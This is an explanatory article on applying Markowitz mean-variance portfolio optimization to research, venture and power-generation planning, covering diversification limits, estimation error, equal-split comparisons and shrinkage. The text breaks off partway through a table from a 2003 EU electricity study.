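# Mean-variance portfolio optimization in public and corporate research planning

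## The mean-variance model and what changes when the assets are research projects

Mean-variance portfolio optimization is a method for dividing a budget among investments with uncertain results. The user estimates each investment's average return, how far the actual return may stray from that average, and how strongly the returns of different investments rise and fall together. The method then finds the mixes with the highest expected return for each level of risk. Harry Markowitz developed it for buyers of shares in *Portfolio Selection* (1952), and it earned him part of the 1990 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences.

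Since the 1970s, planners have applied mean-variance optimization, or models derived from it, to power stations, energy technologies, drug pipelines, vaccine candidates and government research budgets. Like an investor, a research director has a limited budget and a list of options, knows that some will fail, and suspects that some will fail together. Projects that are funded together and judged by their combined result form a portfolio, just as shares do. But research projects differ from shares in several ways. One is that a single success is often all that anyone needs, which changes the best choice of projects even for a planner who does not mind risk.

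### Markowitz's model

An investor who cares only about expected return, the probability-weighted average of an asset's possible payoffs, would put everything into the asset with the highest one. Markowitz rejected this rule because it implies that no diversified portfolio is better than the best single asset, even though diversification is both common and sensible. Under his replacement, investors want high expected return and low variance.

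A project with a 0.3 probability of success pays 100 if it works and nothing otherwise. Its expected return is 0.3 × 100 = 30. Variance is the average squared distance between the outcome and the expected return, here 0.3 × 70² + 0.7 × 30² = 2,100. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 45.8, and is easier to read because it is in the same units as the payoff.

Covariance extends the idea to a pair of projects. For each possible outcome, we multiply the two projects' deviations from their own averages, and the covariance is the average of these products. It is positive if the projects tend to do well or badly together. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between -1 and 1. If each project can only succeed or fail, a correlation of zero means that one project's success doesn't change the other's chances.

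Now suppose a planner puts a share x₁ of the budget into one project and x₂ into another. Write μ for a project's expected return, s for its standard deviation and r for the correlation. The portfolio's expected return E and variance V are

E = x₁μ₁ + x₂μ₂

V = x₁²s₁² + x₂²s₂² + 2x₁x₂ r s₁s₂

With more projects, V has a term like the last one for every pair of projects. The portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of the projects' expected returns. Its standard deviation, however, is lower than the weighted average of their standard deviations unless r equals 1, and all of the model's benefit comes from that difference.

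Suppose the project above is A, and B is a steadier project with an expected return of 20, a standard deviation of 30, and zero correlation with A.

| Share of budget in A | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 23 | 25.1 |
| 60% | 26 | 30.0 |
| 100% | 30 | 45.8 |

A mix with 60% in A, the riskier project, has the same standard deviation as B alone and a higher expected return, so B alone is never the best choice. The standard deviation is lowest with 30% in A. Above that share, any increase in expected return also increases the variance. The mixes with 30% to 100% in A make up the efficient frontier, the set of portfolios that no other portfolio beats on expected return at the same variance.

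Markowitz left the choice of a point on the frontier to the investor. Planners who want the calculation to produce a single answer usually maximize

E − λV

where λ, the risk-aversion parameter, states how much expected return the decision-maker will give up to reduce variance. In the example any λ below about 0.0024 puts the whole budget into A, a λ of about 0.0056 gives the 60% mix, and very high values approach the 30% mix. These numbers mean nothing by themselves, since λ depends on the units of the payoff, and in public planning somebody has to choose it.

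### Why more projects stop helping

Markowitz thought that diversification took more than a long list of holdings. In his example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size that also holds utilities, mines and manufacturers, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. He rejected the older argument that the law of large numbers would bring a big portfolio's result close to its average, because "the returns from securities are too intercorrelated."

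A simple case shows how much this matters. Let n projects each have standard deviation s, let every pair have correlation r, and give each project 1/n of the budget. The projects' own variances then contribute s²/n to the portfolio's variance, and the pairs contribute rs²(n − 1)/n. Adding the two and taking the square root gives

standard deviation = s × sqrt(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, (1 − r)/n approaches zero while r stays the same, so the standard deviation can never fall below s × sqrt(r), however many projects the planner adds. Krause's *Limits to diversification*, a set of University of Bath lecture slides, derives the general result that the variance of an equally weighted portfolio converges on the average covariance between its members. Markowitz (1976) called this the "law of the average covariance" in *Markowitz Revisited*.

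Even an unlimited number of projects with correlation 0.5 is only as steady as two independent ones, and at correlation 0.1 it is only as steady as ten. Stocks behave the same way. Edwin Elton and Martin Gruber calculated in 1977, for a population of 3,290 securities, that a single stock had an average standard deviation of 49.2% a year. Random portfolios of 20 stocks averaged 21.7%, and portfolios of 1,000 still averaged 19.2%. The formula reproduces all three figures when r is about 0.15. A project that could fail for a different reason is therefore worth more to a research portfolio than another project of a kind it already holds.

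### Two projects, and a goal that needs only one success

A planner is considering two projects, each of which pays 100 with probability 0.3 if fully funded. The planner might split one budget between them, so that each success pays 50, or find a second budget and fund both in full. The table gives the results at two levels of correlation.

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that both succeed | 0.09 | 0.195 |
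| Probability that exactly one succeeds | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Probability that neither succeeds | 0.49 | 0.595 |
| One budget, split: expected return | 30 | 30 |
| One budget, split: standard deviation | 32.4 | 39.7 |
| Both funded in full: chance of at least one success | 0.51 | 0.405 |

Splitting the budget between two projects keeps the expected return at 30. It cuts the standard deviation from 45.8 to 32.4 if the projects are independent, but only to 39.7 if their correlation is 0.5. A planner with λ = 0 gains nothing from the split in either case. The model works this way for shares, where payoffs add up and two successes are worth twice as much as one.

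Research payoffs are often not additive. A second working vaccine against the same disease is useful, but far less so than the first. Under a first-success objective, the planner meets the goal once at least one project succeeds, and further successes add little. Suppose that meeting the goal is worth 100, each project has a 30% chance of success, and the planner can fully fund two. Two independent projects have an expected value of 51, and two with a correlation of 0.5 have an expected value of 40.5. If the two projects always succeed or fail together, the expected value is 30, the same as for a single project. Correlation therefore affects the expected value as well as the variance, so even a risk-neutral planner should diversify.

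The second-best project on paper may therefore be the wrong one to add. If the first project has a 0.3 chance of success, adding a second with the same chance and a correlation of 0.5 with the first raises the probability that at least one succeeds by 0.105. An independent project with half that chance, 0.15, raises it by the same amount.

The case for spreading is weaker when the budget is fixed, because each project then gets less money. Two independent half-funded projects are more likely to produce at least one success than one fully funded project only if each has a chance of success above about 0.163, a little over half of the original 0.3. If a half-funded project produces almost nothing, it is better to fund one project fully, even when the objective is only to get a first success.

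With three or more projects, pairwise correlations are no longer enough to determine the probabilities, so the planner has to ask why the projects would fail together. They may share a common cause of failure. Suppose all the projects rely on an assumption that holds with probability 0.46, and that each then succeeds with probability 0.65. Each project's overall chance is 0.3 and each pair has a correlation of about 0.5, as before. But the chance of at least one success can never exceed 0.46, however many such projects the planner funds. Under a first-success objective, the shared assumption therefore limits the probability of success, much as correlation limits how far diversification can reduce the standard deviation.

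By the late 1950s, economists were studying this problem separately from portfolio theory. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked how many competing projects the US Air Force should run towards one goal. He concluded that running several made most sense when the technical advance sought was large, when nobody knew which alternative was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when any single approach is less likely to work.

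The arithmetic behind that finding is short. If each of n independent projects succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the nth project adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Let success be worth 100 and let each project cost 5. The planner should then fund four projects at p = 0.5, six at p = 0.3 and seven at p = 0.1. (Below p = 0.05 even the first is not worth its cost, so the pattern does not run on forever.)

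Independence is harder to achieve when several funders choose projects at once. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, observe that many of the possible approaches to an open scientific problem are public knowledge. Funders who know of the same approaches may well favour the same one, and a funder who looks only at its own grants will not notice the overlap.

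### Whether a government should mind variance

Where payoffs do add up, the planner still needs a value for λ. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government should set it to zero. Suppose n taxpayers share a project equally. If the whole project has variance V, each taxpayer's share has variance V/n², because dividing a payoff by n divides its variance by n². The amount a person would pay to avoid a small risk is roughly proportional to its variance. The total cost of the risk across n people is therefore roughly proportional to V/n, which becomes negligible in a large population. The government can then judge the project on its expected net benefit alone.

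Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, list the conditions for this result. The government collects all the benefits, pays all the costs and passes on the difference through taxes; the project's return is independent of people's other income; and each person's share shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Foldes and Rees doubt that many real projects meet these conditions. Returns on infrastructure and basic industry follow national income closely. Some projects benefit only a small group, who bear the risk themselves. The total benefit of a public good grows with the population, so each person's share does not shrink.

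That last objection is the important one for research. If a vaccine programme fails, everyone goes without the vaccine. Each person bears the whole risk rather than a share of it, so the total cost of bearing it rises with the number of people. The Arrow-Lind argument therefore works much better for research that brings money into the treasury, such as licence income, than for research that produces knowledge everybody uses or protects everybody from a danger.

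A second argument for the same conclusion is that a government runs so many projects that their separate risks cancel out. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* distinguishes this argument from Arrow and Lind's. Pooling projects this way is diversification again, so the same floor applies, and the risk that moves with the whole economy remains. The British Treasury's Green Book ignores that risk on the grounds that most projects are small relative to the economy, while many other countries count it, according to the OECD. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Baumstark and Gollier, 2014) likewise confines the theorem to benefits that are independent of the economy's overall risk and that reach a large population.

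A project's covariance with everything else can also count in its favour. In an example from the OECD, a farmer earns 5,000 pounds in a normal year and 4,000 in a flood, which has a probability of 0.2. Flood defences bring a net gain of 350 in a flood and a net loss of 100 otherwise. They lose 10 on average but cut the variance of the farmer's total income from 160,000 to 48,400, so a moderately risk-averse farmer is better off with them. Research that brings the largest benefits when things go badly reduces overall risk in the same way, and a planner who looks only at a project's own variance will undervalue it.

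### Correlation among long shots: two venture-capital models

Venture-capital funds back young companies, most of which disappoint, so their portfolios resemble a research programme more closely than a share portfolio does. In *Beyond Picking Winners*, Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) simulated such portfolios with and without correlation between deals. Each deal gets a hidden score that combines its own luck with factors it shares with other deals (type of founder, location and market). The deal succeeds if its score clears a threshold, which is set so that the deal's chance of success is the same with or without the shared factors. The results below are for 40 deals, half with first-time founders and half with repeat founders, spread across regions.

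| Number of successes among 40 deals | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.25 | 5.26 |
| Standard deviation | 2.12 | 4.24 |
| Chance of at least one | 99.63% | 95.22% |
| Chance of at least three | 91.28% | 70.97% |
| Chance of ten or more | 2.97% | 15.34% |

The expected number of successes stays the same, but the standard deviation doubles. By the equal-correlation formula, an average correlation between outcomes of only about 0.08 is enough to double it in a portfolio of 40 projects. A planner comparing two projects might round that correlation to zero, but it matters a great deal across a whole programme. Correlation makes very good results more likely as well as bad ones, which a fund hoping for a cluster of winners may welcome. A planner who values only the first success gains nothing from a cluster and is left with the higher chance of bad results.

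The table is a good demonstration of what a small correlation does, but it does not measure how strongly the outcomes of venture deals are correlated. Liang and colleagues fitted the correlation to the frequency with which pairs of deals both succeeded, in a set of 9,255 deals. But across all the pairs in a single sample, that frequency is the product of the groups' success rates. First-time founders succeeded 8.39% of the time, and the square of that is 0.70%, exactly the published frequency for pairs of them. For repeat founders, the square of 32.46% is 10.5%, and the published frequency is 10.49%. Independent deals would produce the same numbers. The fitted correlation must therefore come largely from the success probabilities that Liang and colleagues assigned to the deals, which average 17.3% for repeat founders, far below the observed rate. They acknowledge that the estimated dependence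 rests on those assigned probabilities, and that their sample's overall success rate of about 9% is well above the 2% or so usual in venture investing.

A companion model in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) assumes rarer successes. It gives each of 40 deals a 4% chance of exceptional success, so the expected number is 1.6 whether or not the deals are correlated. The chance of having none is 19.6% if the deals are independent and 32.4% if they are correlated. An investor who needs at least one exceptional success therefore has about the same chance with 40 correlated deals as with 28 independent ones. Spreading the deals over five sectors reduces the chance of having none to 29.2%, but it rises to 32.5% when the model also links deals by region and founder type, so a manager who tracks only sectors can overestimate how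 diversified a portfolio is.

The correlations here are also largely assumptions. Sakamoto and colleagues lacked data on private companies, so they took the pattern of correlation from public share prices between 2020 and 2025 and set its average strength at 0.12, a value taken from loan default modelling.

### Other ways in which research departs from the model

For shares, an analyst can start with past prices. Markowitz suggested computing tentative averages and covariances from the record and then adjusting them by judgment, though he left aside the question of how investors should form their beliefs. A research project has no price history and may be the first of its kind, so nearly all the estimates must come from judgment. This makes estimation error, the gap between the true figures and those fed into the model, a serious concern. Shares also come in any quantity, whereas half a clinical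 trial or half a reactor may be worth nothing, so planners often have to choose between funding a project fully and not funding it. Research funding also changes a project's chances of success, while an ordinary investor's purchase of shares doesn't affect the company's prospects. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) models a related case in which investment itself makes a technology cheaper. A planner with no risk aversion then puts everything into one technology, and only a sufficiently risk-averse one diversifies. Finally, a shareholder can usually sell the same day for most of what the shares were worth, but a half-finished research project has no such market. A planner who drops one saves the money not yet spent but recovers little of the rest.

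## How errors in the inputs distort the answer: tests on share portfolios

Share markets have decades of monthly prices, so mean-variance optimization has better data there than almost anywhere else. But optimized share portfolios often do worse than an equal split, in which each of N options gets 1/N of the budget. The main cause is estimation error. Research planners have far less data than investors, so they should expect larger errors.

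### Why optimization favours overestimated options

Optimization gives the most money to options with high estimated returns, low estimated variances and low estimated correlations with the rest. Some of these options only look good because of errors in the estimates, and the calculation can't distinguish them from the ones that are good. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) wrote that the method's major problem is its tendency to maximize the effects of input errors, and warned that without constraints the result can be worse than dividing the money equally. He still preferred the method to many ad hoc ways of combining an investor's goals, constraints and information.

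A simulation can show the effect of input errors because the true figures are known. In *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, Broadie invented five securities with true expected returns between 0.6% and 2.2% a month, generated 24 months of random returns from them, and estimated all the inputs from those months. The third security had a true expected return of 1.4%, but it did well by chance, so its estimated return was 4.2%. The portfolio with the highest estimated return therefore consisted entirely of that security. An investor who bought it would have expected 4.2% a month but earned 1.4% on average, while the best security had a true expected return of 2.2%.

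The same bias affects anyone who picks the highest of several estimates, with or without a portfolio model. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The table shows how the average disappointment changes as the true values move apart. Its figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error made the disappointments in the original paper too small.

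| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse also grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, the highest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, and the highest of thirty is 2.04 too high. A funder who screens thirty proposals should expect the top-rated one to do worse than estimated, even if every reviewer is unbiased.

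### How far a small error moves the split

Two assets, A and B, have the same variance s² and a correlation of r. The planner believes that A's expected return is higher than B's by d, and maximizes E − (g/2)V, where g is risk aversion. (This is the earlier objective with λ = g/2.) If x is the share of the budget in A, then

E = μ_B + xd

V = s² [x² + (1 − x)² + 2x(1 − x)r]

A small increase in x raises E at the rate d and raises (g/2)V at the rate g s²(1 − r)(2x − 1). At the best split the two rates are equal, which gives

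x = 1/2 + d / (2g s²(1 − r))

In the next example, A and B have the same true expected return, so the best split is 50:50, but the planner overestimates A's expected return by one percentage point a year. The table uses g = 3 and s = 0.2. Its last column compares the loss with the whole benefit of diversification, which is the increase in E − (g/2)V when the planner moves from a single asset to a 50:50 split.

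| Correlation | Share in A | Part of the diversification benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 69% |

When A and B are highly correlated, moving money from one to the other adds little variance, so even a small apparent advantage justifies a large move. At a correlation of 0.9, an error of 1.2 points puts the whole budget into A. If the investor can also sell short, which means betting against an asset by holding a negative share of it, the answer can be absurd. *1/N*, a 2006 draft by Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal, gives an example with two identical assets that have a correlation of 0.99. When the return of one is estimated at 9% instead of the true 8%, the calculation puts 635% of the budget into that asset and −535% into the other.

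A research planner can't give a project a negative share of the budget, but small input errors can still move the shares widely between 0% and 100%. Two projects that use nearly the same technique are like the assets in the table's last row, so a small error in comparing them can decide which one gets almost all the money.

The formula also shows that, as long as neither asset reaches 0% or 100%, optimization beats the equal split only if the error in the planner's estimate of the difference in expected return is smaller than the true difference. The optimized split misses the best split by an amount proportional to that error, while the equal split misses it by an amount proportional to the true difference.

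Past returns rarely give that much accuracy. If returns in different years are independent, the difference estimated from T years of data has a standard error of s × sqrt(2(1 − r)/T). For two uncorrelated assets with s = 0.2, ten years of data give a standard error of 8.9 percentage points. If A's true advantage is two points, it takes 200 years of data to reduce the standard error to that size.

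### Which errors cost most

In 1993, Chopra and Ziemba compared the effects of errors in means, variances and covariances. *A note on effect of errors in input parameters* (Dupačová and Petráš, 2015) describes and extends their experiment. Chopra and Ziemba took ten randomly chosen stocks from the Dow Jones Industrial Average, calculated the inputs from monthly returns between 1980 and 1989, and treated these as the true values. They then changed one type of input at a time by random percentages, repeating this 100 times, and measured the proportional loss in the portfolio's risk-adjusted value. Errors in means caused more than ten times as much loss as errors in variances, and more than twenty times as much as errors in covariances.

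Investors and textbooks often repeat this result, but Chopra and Ziemba used only one level of risk aversion, λ = 0.02. Dupačová and Petráš repeated the experiment at higher levels. The table gives the average loss when the random errors have a standard deviation equal to 10% of each input's value.

| Type of input with errors | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 2.37% | 0.34% | 0.01% |
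| Variances | 0.26% | 1.86% | 1.13% |
| Covariances | 0.10% | 0.85% | 0.49% |

The ranking starts to reverse at λ of about 0.1. The pattern of losses implies these returns are in per cent, in which case λ = 0.02 corresponds to g = 4 in the formula above and λ = 0.1 to g = 20. Means therefore matter most to an investor with ordinary risk aversion. An extremely cautious investor mainly wants the lowest-variance portfolio, for which expected returns hardly matter.

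The experiment applies errors of the same percentage size to every type of input. In practice, expected returns are also much harder to estimate than the other inputs, which gives investors a second reason to worry most about them. In Broadie's 24-month example, the third security's estimated mean return was three times its true value, but all five estimated standard deviations were within 20% of their true values.

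### Optimized portfolios against an equal split

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) ran the best-known test on real returns in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*. They compared 14 optimizing rules with an equal split on seven sets of monthly returns. The rules included Markowitz's original method and many later versions meant to reduce estimation error. For each rule, they used the previous 120 months of returns to choose a portfolio, held it for the next month, then moved the window forward by one month and repeated the process to the end of the data.

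None of the 14 methods was consistently better than the equal split. DeMiguel and colleagues judged them by the Sharpe ratio (average return above the riskless rate, divided by the standard deviation), the riskless return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, and the amount of trading required. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from the 2006 draft for three of the datasets. The "with hindsight" column shows what Markowitz's method could have achieved if the investor had known the averages and covariances of the whole period from the start.

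| Dataset | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized on past data | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indices | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

With perfect inputs, optimization would have at least doubled the Sharpe ratio of an equal split in two of these datasets, but estimation error more than cancelled this gain. The calculated share for one international index ranged over more than 250,000 percentage points during the test, and no investor could have made the trades this required.

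Short selling causes much of that instability, so the rules that forbid it are a better guide for research budgets. Without short sales, Markowitz's method had a lower Sharpe ratio than the equal split in four of the six datasets for which the draft reports results, and a higher one in the other two. Rules that ignored expected returns and were designed for low variance without short sales were among the best performers, and did about as well as the equal split.

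DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data Markowitz's method would need. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the means, the number of months at which optimization draws level is

M = N / (S² − S_e²)

where N is the number of assets, S is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S_e that of the equal split. For the US share market they used 0.15 and 0.12. With 25 assets the formula gives about 3,090 months, or 257 years, and with 50 assets it gives twice as many. They put the requirement at more than 3,000 and more than 6,000 months when the covariances need estimating too, so nearly all of the burden comes from the means.

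The result depends heavily on how good the equal split is. If the best possible portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and the equal split has 0.20, optimization needs a little over 200 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets. In simulations with ten assets and 360 months of data, Markowitz's method did worse than the equal split when the assets had typical amounts of independent risk, but better when that risk was nearly four times as high. Optimization is most likely to help when there are few options, a long record and large true differences between the options.

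### The case for optimizing anyway

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes these results to the inputs. An average over a short window can imply that investors should expect a loss or a huge gain from shares, just because the last few years went that way. Kritzman and colleagues argued that optimized portfolios usually beat equal weights when the expected returns come from longer records, even if the estimates are otherwise naive. They restated the case in 2025, objecting that equal weighting ignores all information about returns, risks and correlations.

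Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (*In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*) find that an investor with even modest forecasting ability benefits substantially from mean-variance optimization and gains from having more assets to choose among. DeMiguel and colleagues found that more assets made results worse, but their investor knew only recent averages. The usefulness of optimization in research planning therefore depends largely on whether experts can forecast success better than a naive rule.

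Kritzman had also argued in 2006 that the talk of error maximization was hype. The two-asset formula gives this view some support: the error that moves the share from 50% to 92% costs the investor only about 0.2 percentage points a year, because the two assets are so similar. Michaud (2019) replied by simulating 60-month histories for one of Kritzman's own examples, with eight national share indices. At a middle level of risk aversion, the equal split scored 3.0 on a measure of risk-adjusted return, and the optimized portfolios averaged 1.3. In a second example, with four very different indices, the two came out about equal. (Michaud runs a firm that has its own method of optimization, and State Street, a financial company, published the 2025 restatement by Kritzman and colleagues.)

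### Shrinking the estimates

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which means pulling each estimate towards a common or prior value. For expected returns, let the true values of the options vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, and let an estimate have an error with standard deviation σ. If both follow normal distributions, the best corrected value is

m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

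To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler proposed moving estimates toward the average, with less reliable estimates moved closer to it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, mentions a similar treatment in a paper published a year after theirs.

Shrinkage can change how projects rank. Suppose m = 20 and τ = 10, and a speculative project has an estimated return of 40 with an error of 20, while a well-studied project has an estimated return of 35 with an error of 5. The corrected values are 24 and 32, so the well-studied project is the better choice. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the order stays the same but the differences shrink. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, halving the estimated difference reduces the share in A from 92% to 71%.

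This works well when m, τ and σ are about right, but they are also estimates. In tests by DeMiguel and colleagues, a standard shrinkage rule for expected returns did only slightly better than Markowitz's original method. Its portfolios still relied too much on recent averages.

Covariances need a different treatment because there are so many of them. A portfolio of 50 assets has 1,225 pairs. An analyst can average the estimated covariances with those from a simpler model, such as one that gives every pair the same correlation. This is called shrinkage, and Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao (2021) find that it improves performance. Forbidding short sales has a similar effect because it limits how much an extreme estimate can change the portfolio.

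The Black-Litterman model, which Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed at Goldman Sachs in 1990, starts from the expected returns that would make the market's current mix of assets the best one. The formula above can be used in reverse to find them. If the market holds 60% of A and 40% of B, with g = 3, s = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the implied advantage of A is 1.2 percentage points. The investor then adds personal views, each with a level of confidence, and the portfolio moves away from the market mix only as far as those views justify. Research has no market prices to start from. A planner could use the current division of funding instead, but that may reflect habit or fashion more than considered judgment about returns.

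### When an equal split is the cautious choice

Robust optimization includes uncertainty about the inputs in the calculation. The planner specifies a range of possible inputs and chooses the portfolio whose worst result within that range is least bad. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, proved that this approach leads to an equal split when the range is wide enough.

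Their investor has an estimated probability distribution of returns but considers every distribution within a distance κ of it. When the investor measures risk by expected loss and standard deviation, the worst case for a portfolio with shares w₁ to w_N is

worst-case risk = estimated risk + C × κ × sqrt(w₁² + ... + w_N²)

where C depends only on risk aversion. The square root equals 1 if all the money is in one asset and 1/sqrt(N) if the investor divides it equally, which is the lowest possible value. As κ grows, the last term outweighs everything in the original estimates and the best portfolio approaches the equal split. In a test on seven indices of shares, bonds, property and gold, the portfolios came close to equal shares even at low values of κ.

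The proof assumes that the planner is equally ignorant about every option. A planner who understands one project much better than the others has no reason to treat them all alike. Pflug and colleagues do not recommend equal splits in general, and they mention that the resulting allocation depends on which options are listed. In experiments by Benartzi and Thaler, savers who split their money equally put more into shares when their pension plan listed more share funds. Likewise, a research funder who splits money equally among ten fields would raise one field's share from 10% to 18% by listing it as two.

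*Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the theorem to charitable giving. It treats keeping the money as one more option, which gets only 1/N of the budget if its effects are as uncertain as those of the other options. In that case, great uncertainty is a reason to spread donations rather than withhold them.

The conclusion reverses if the planner knows each option's own prospects but not how the options move together. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, show that in the worst case all the assets rise and fall together, so spreading money across them gives no protection. Under several common measures of risk, the cautious choice is then to put everything into the single best asset. A research planner who plans for the worst case therefore has to decide which is less certain,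 the projects' chances of success or the links between them.

### When only the ranking is known

Sometimes a planner has no credible numbers at all but can still put the options in order. Börner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *On Capital Allocation under Information Constraints*, work out how to divide money in that case, with a venture-capital fund as their example. Each company has a hidden success factor that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and the investor knows only whose factor is higher. Extra money helps each company, but by less and less. For an investor who doesn't mind risk, the best shares are then roughly

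share of option i = 2i / (n(n + 1))

where n is the number of options and i counts upwards from the worst.

| Number of options | Shares, from worst to best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33%, 67% |
| 3 | 17%, 33%, 50% |
| 4 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |
| 5 | 7%, 13%, 20%, 27%, 33% |

The shares depend only slightly on how quickly returns diminish. With two options, the weaker one always gets between 27% and 33%.

Börner and colleagues prove that using a correct ranking never does worse than an equal split. If money and the success factor matter equally in their model, the best split based on a correct ranking raises expected output by only about 2% with two options and 4% with five. A wrong ranking loses more than a right one gains. With two options, a one-third to two-thirds split gains 1.9% if the order is right and loses 4.8% if it is wrong. If the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the gap between the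 options, the planner has to rank them correctly about 71% of the time to do better than an equal split.

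## Electricity generation: choosing a mix of power sources

Electricity planning is one of the applications of mean-variance optimization that most closely resemble its original use, choosing financial investments. Coal, oil and gas have long price records, so a planner can measure how closely their costs move together. A large country also has so many power stations that the planner can treat each technology's share as freely adjustable.

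Bar-Lev and Katz pioneered this use of the method in 1976. They calculated efficient frontiers for the fossil fuels that American electric utilities bought in each region, then compared them with the utilities' actual purchases. According to Roques, Newbery and Nuttall (2006) in *Fuel mix diversification incentives in liberalised electricity markets*, the utilities had generally diversified efficiently but had chosen mixes with high returns and high risk. Bar-Lev and Katz blamed regulation. A utility needed its regulator's consent to change its prices, and *Optimal Power Generation Portfolios with Renewables* (Adams and Jamasb, 2016) reports that the regulator focused on the fuel's cost and gave little attention to its risk. The utilities' customers might therefore have chosen a different mix on the frontier.

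### The 2003 study of the European Union

Shimon Awerbuch and Martin Berger extended the method from fuel purchases to whole power systems in a 2003 paper for the International Energy Agency. A companion report, *Versorgungssicherheit und Diversifizierung der Energieversorgung in der EU* (Berger, Awerbuch and Haas, 2003), gives the calculation in detail. It covers gas, coal, oil, nuclear and wind power, which together produced 86% of the EU's electricity in 2000.

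Berger and colleagues defined a power station's return as the inverse of its cost, since it has no return in the financial sense. An existing gas plant that produced electricity at 2.76 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) had a return of 1/2.76, or 0.362 kWh per cent. They measured risk as the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in cost. They used percentage changes because an expensive fuel would otherwise look riskier just for having a higher price.

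Each technology's cost was itself a small portfolio of up to four costs, weighted by their share of the total.

| Type of cost | Standard deviation of yearly change | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Measured for each fuel | Prices from 1989 to 2000 |
| Variable operation and maintenance | 20.1% | US share index |
| Fixed operation and maintenance | 8.7% | US corporate bonds |
| Building a new coal or gas plant | 20.1% | US share index |
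| Building a wind farm | 0% | Assumption |

Only the fuel figures describe the electricity industry. Berger and colleagues had no adequate records of maintenance costs, so they reasoned that fixed maintenance costs resemble a company's interest payments and that variable maintenance costs rise and fall with the economy. They treated wind farms as free of construction risk because developers build them quickly and in small units.

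The correlations also came partly from data and partly from judgment. Those calculated from price records were 0.48 for gas and coal, 0.46 for gas and oil, and −0.27 for gas and uranium. Berger and colleagues chose the rest by judgment. They used 0.7 between the same type of maintenance or construction cost at two different technologies, 0.1 between different types, and zero between any of these costs and fuel costs.

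These choices made wind very safe. Fixed maintenance was its only risky cost and made up 24% of the total, so wind's standard deviation was about 0.24 × 8.7%, or 2.1%. At an existing gas plant, fuel alone was 66% of the cost.

### How wind could lower risk without raising cost

The simplest version of the study counted only fuel risk, so wind had no risk. Wind cost 3.97 cents per kWh, compared with 2.76 for gas and 3.14 for coal. Berger and colleagues combined 30% wind with 70% of a mix of gas, coal and some nuclear power. The part without wind cost about 3.12 cents, so the combination cost 0.3 × 3.97 + 0.7 × 3.12 = 3.38 cents. The EU's actual conventional mix cost almost the same, 3.37 cents, but was riskier.

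The costs match because nuclear power, at 3.95 cents, fell from 40% of the actual conventional mix to 12% of the combination. Wind therefore mostly replaced a source that cost just as much, and the share of cheap gas rose. The case for expensive renewables was weaker in Awerbuch's earlier American study, which had no nuclear power. With coal power at 8 cents and riskless renewables at 12 cents, adding 3% to 6% of renewables improved the mix. If renewables also cost 8 cents, their share could reach 25% without raising the overall cost.

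The full version of the European study counted all the risks and planned for 2010. It capped output from existing plants at its 2000 level and wind at 7.9% of the total, an outside estimate of what was achievable by 2010. The table shows percentage shares of generation. I calculated the last row by weighting each source's cost by its share.

| Source | Actual, 2000 | Official projection, 2010 | Efficient mix, cost as in 2000 | Efficient mix, lower cost |
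|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing gas | 20.1 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| New gas | 0 | 16.5 | 2.4 | 26.8 |
| Existing coal | 31.7 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| New coal | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Oil | 7.7 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 39.5 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 13.4 |
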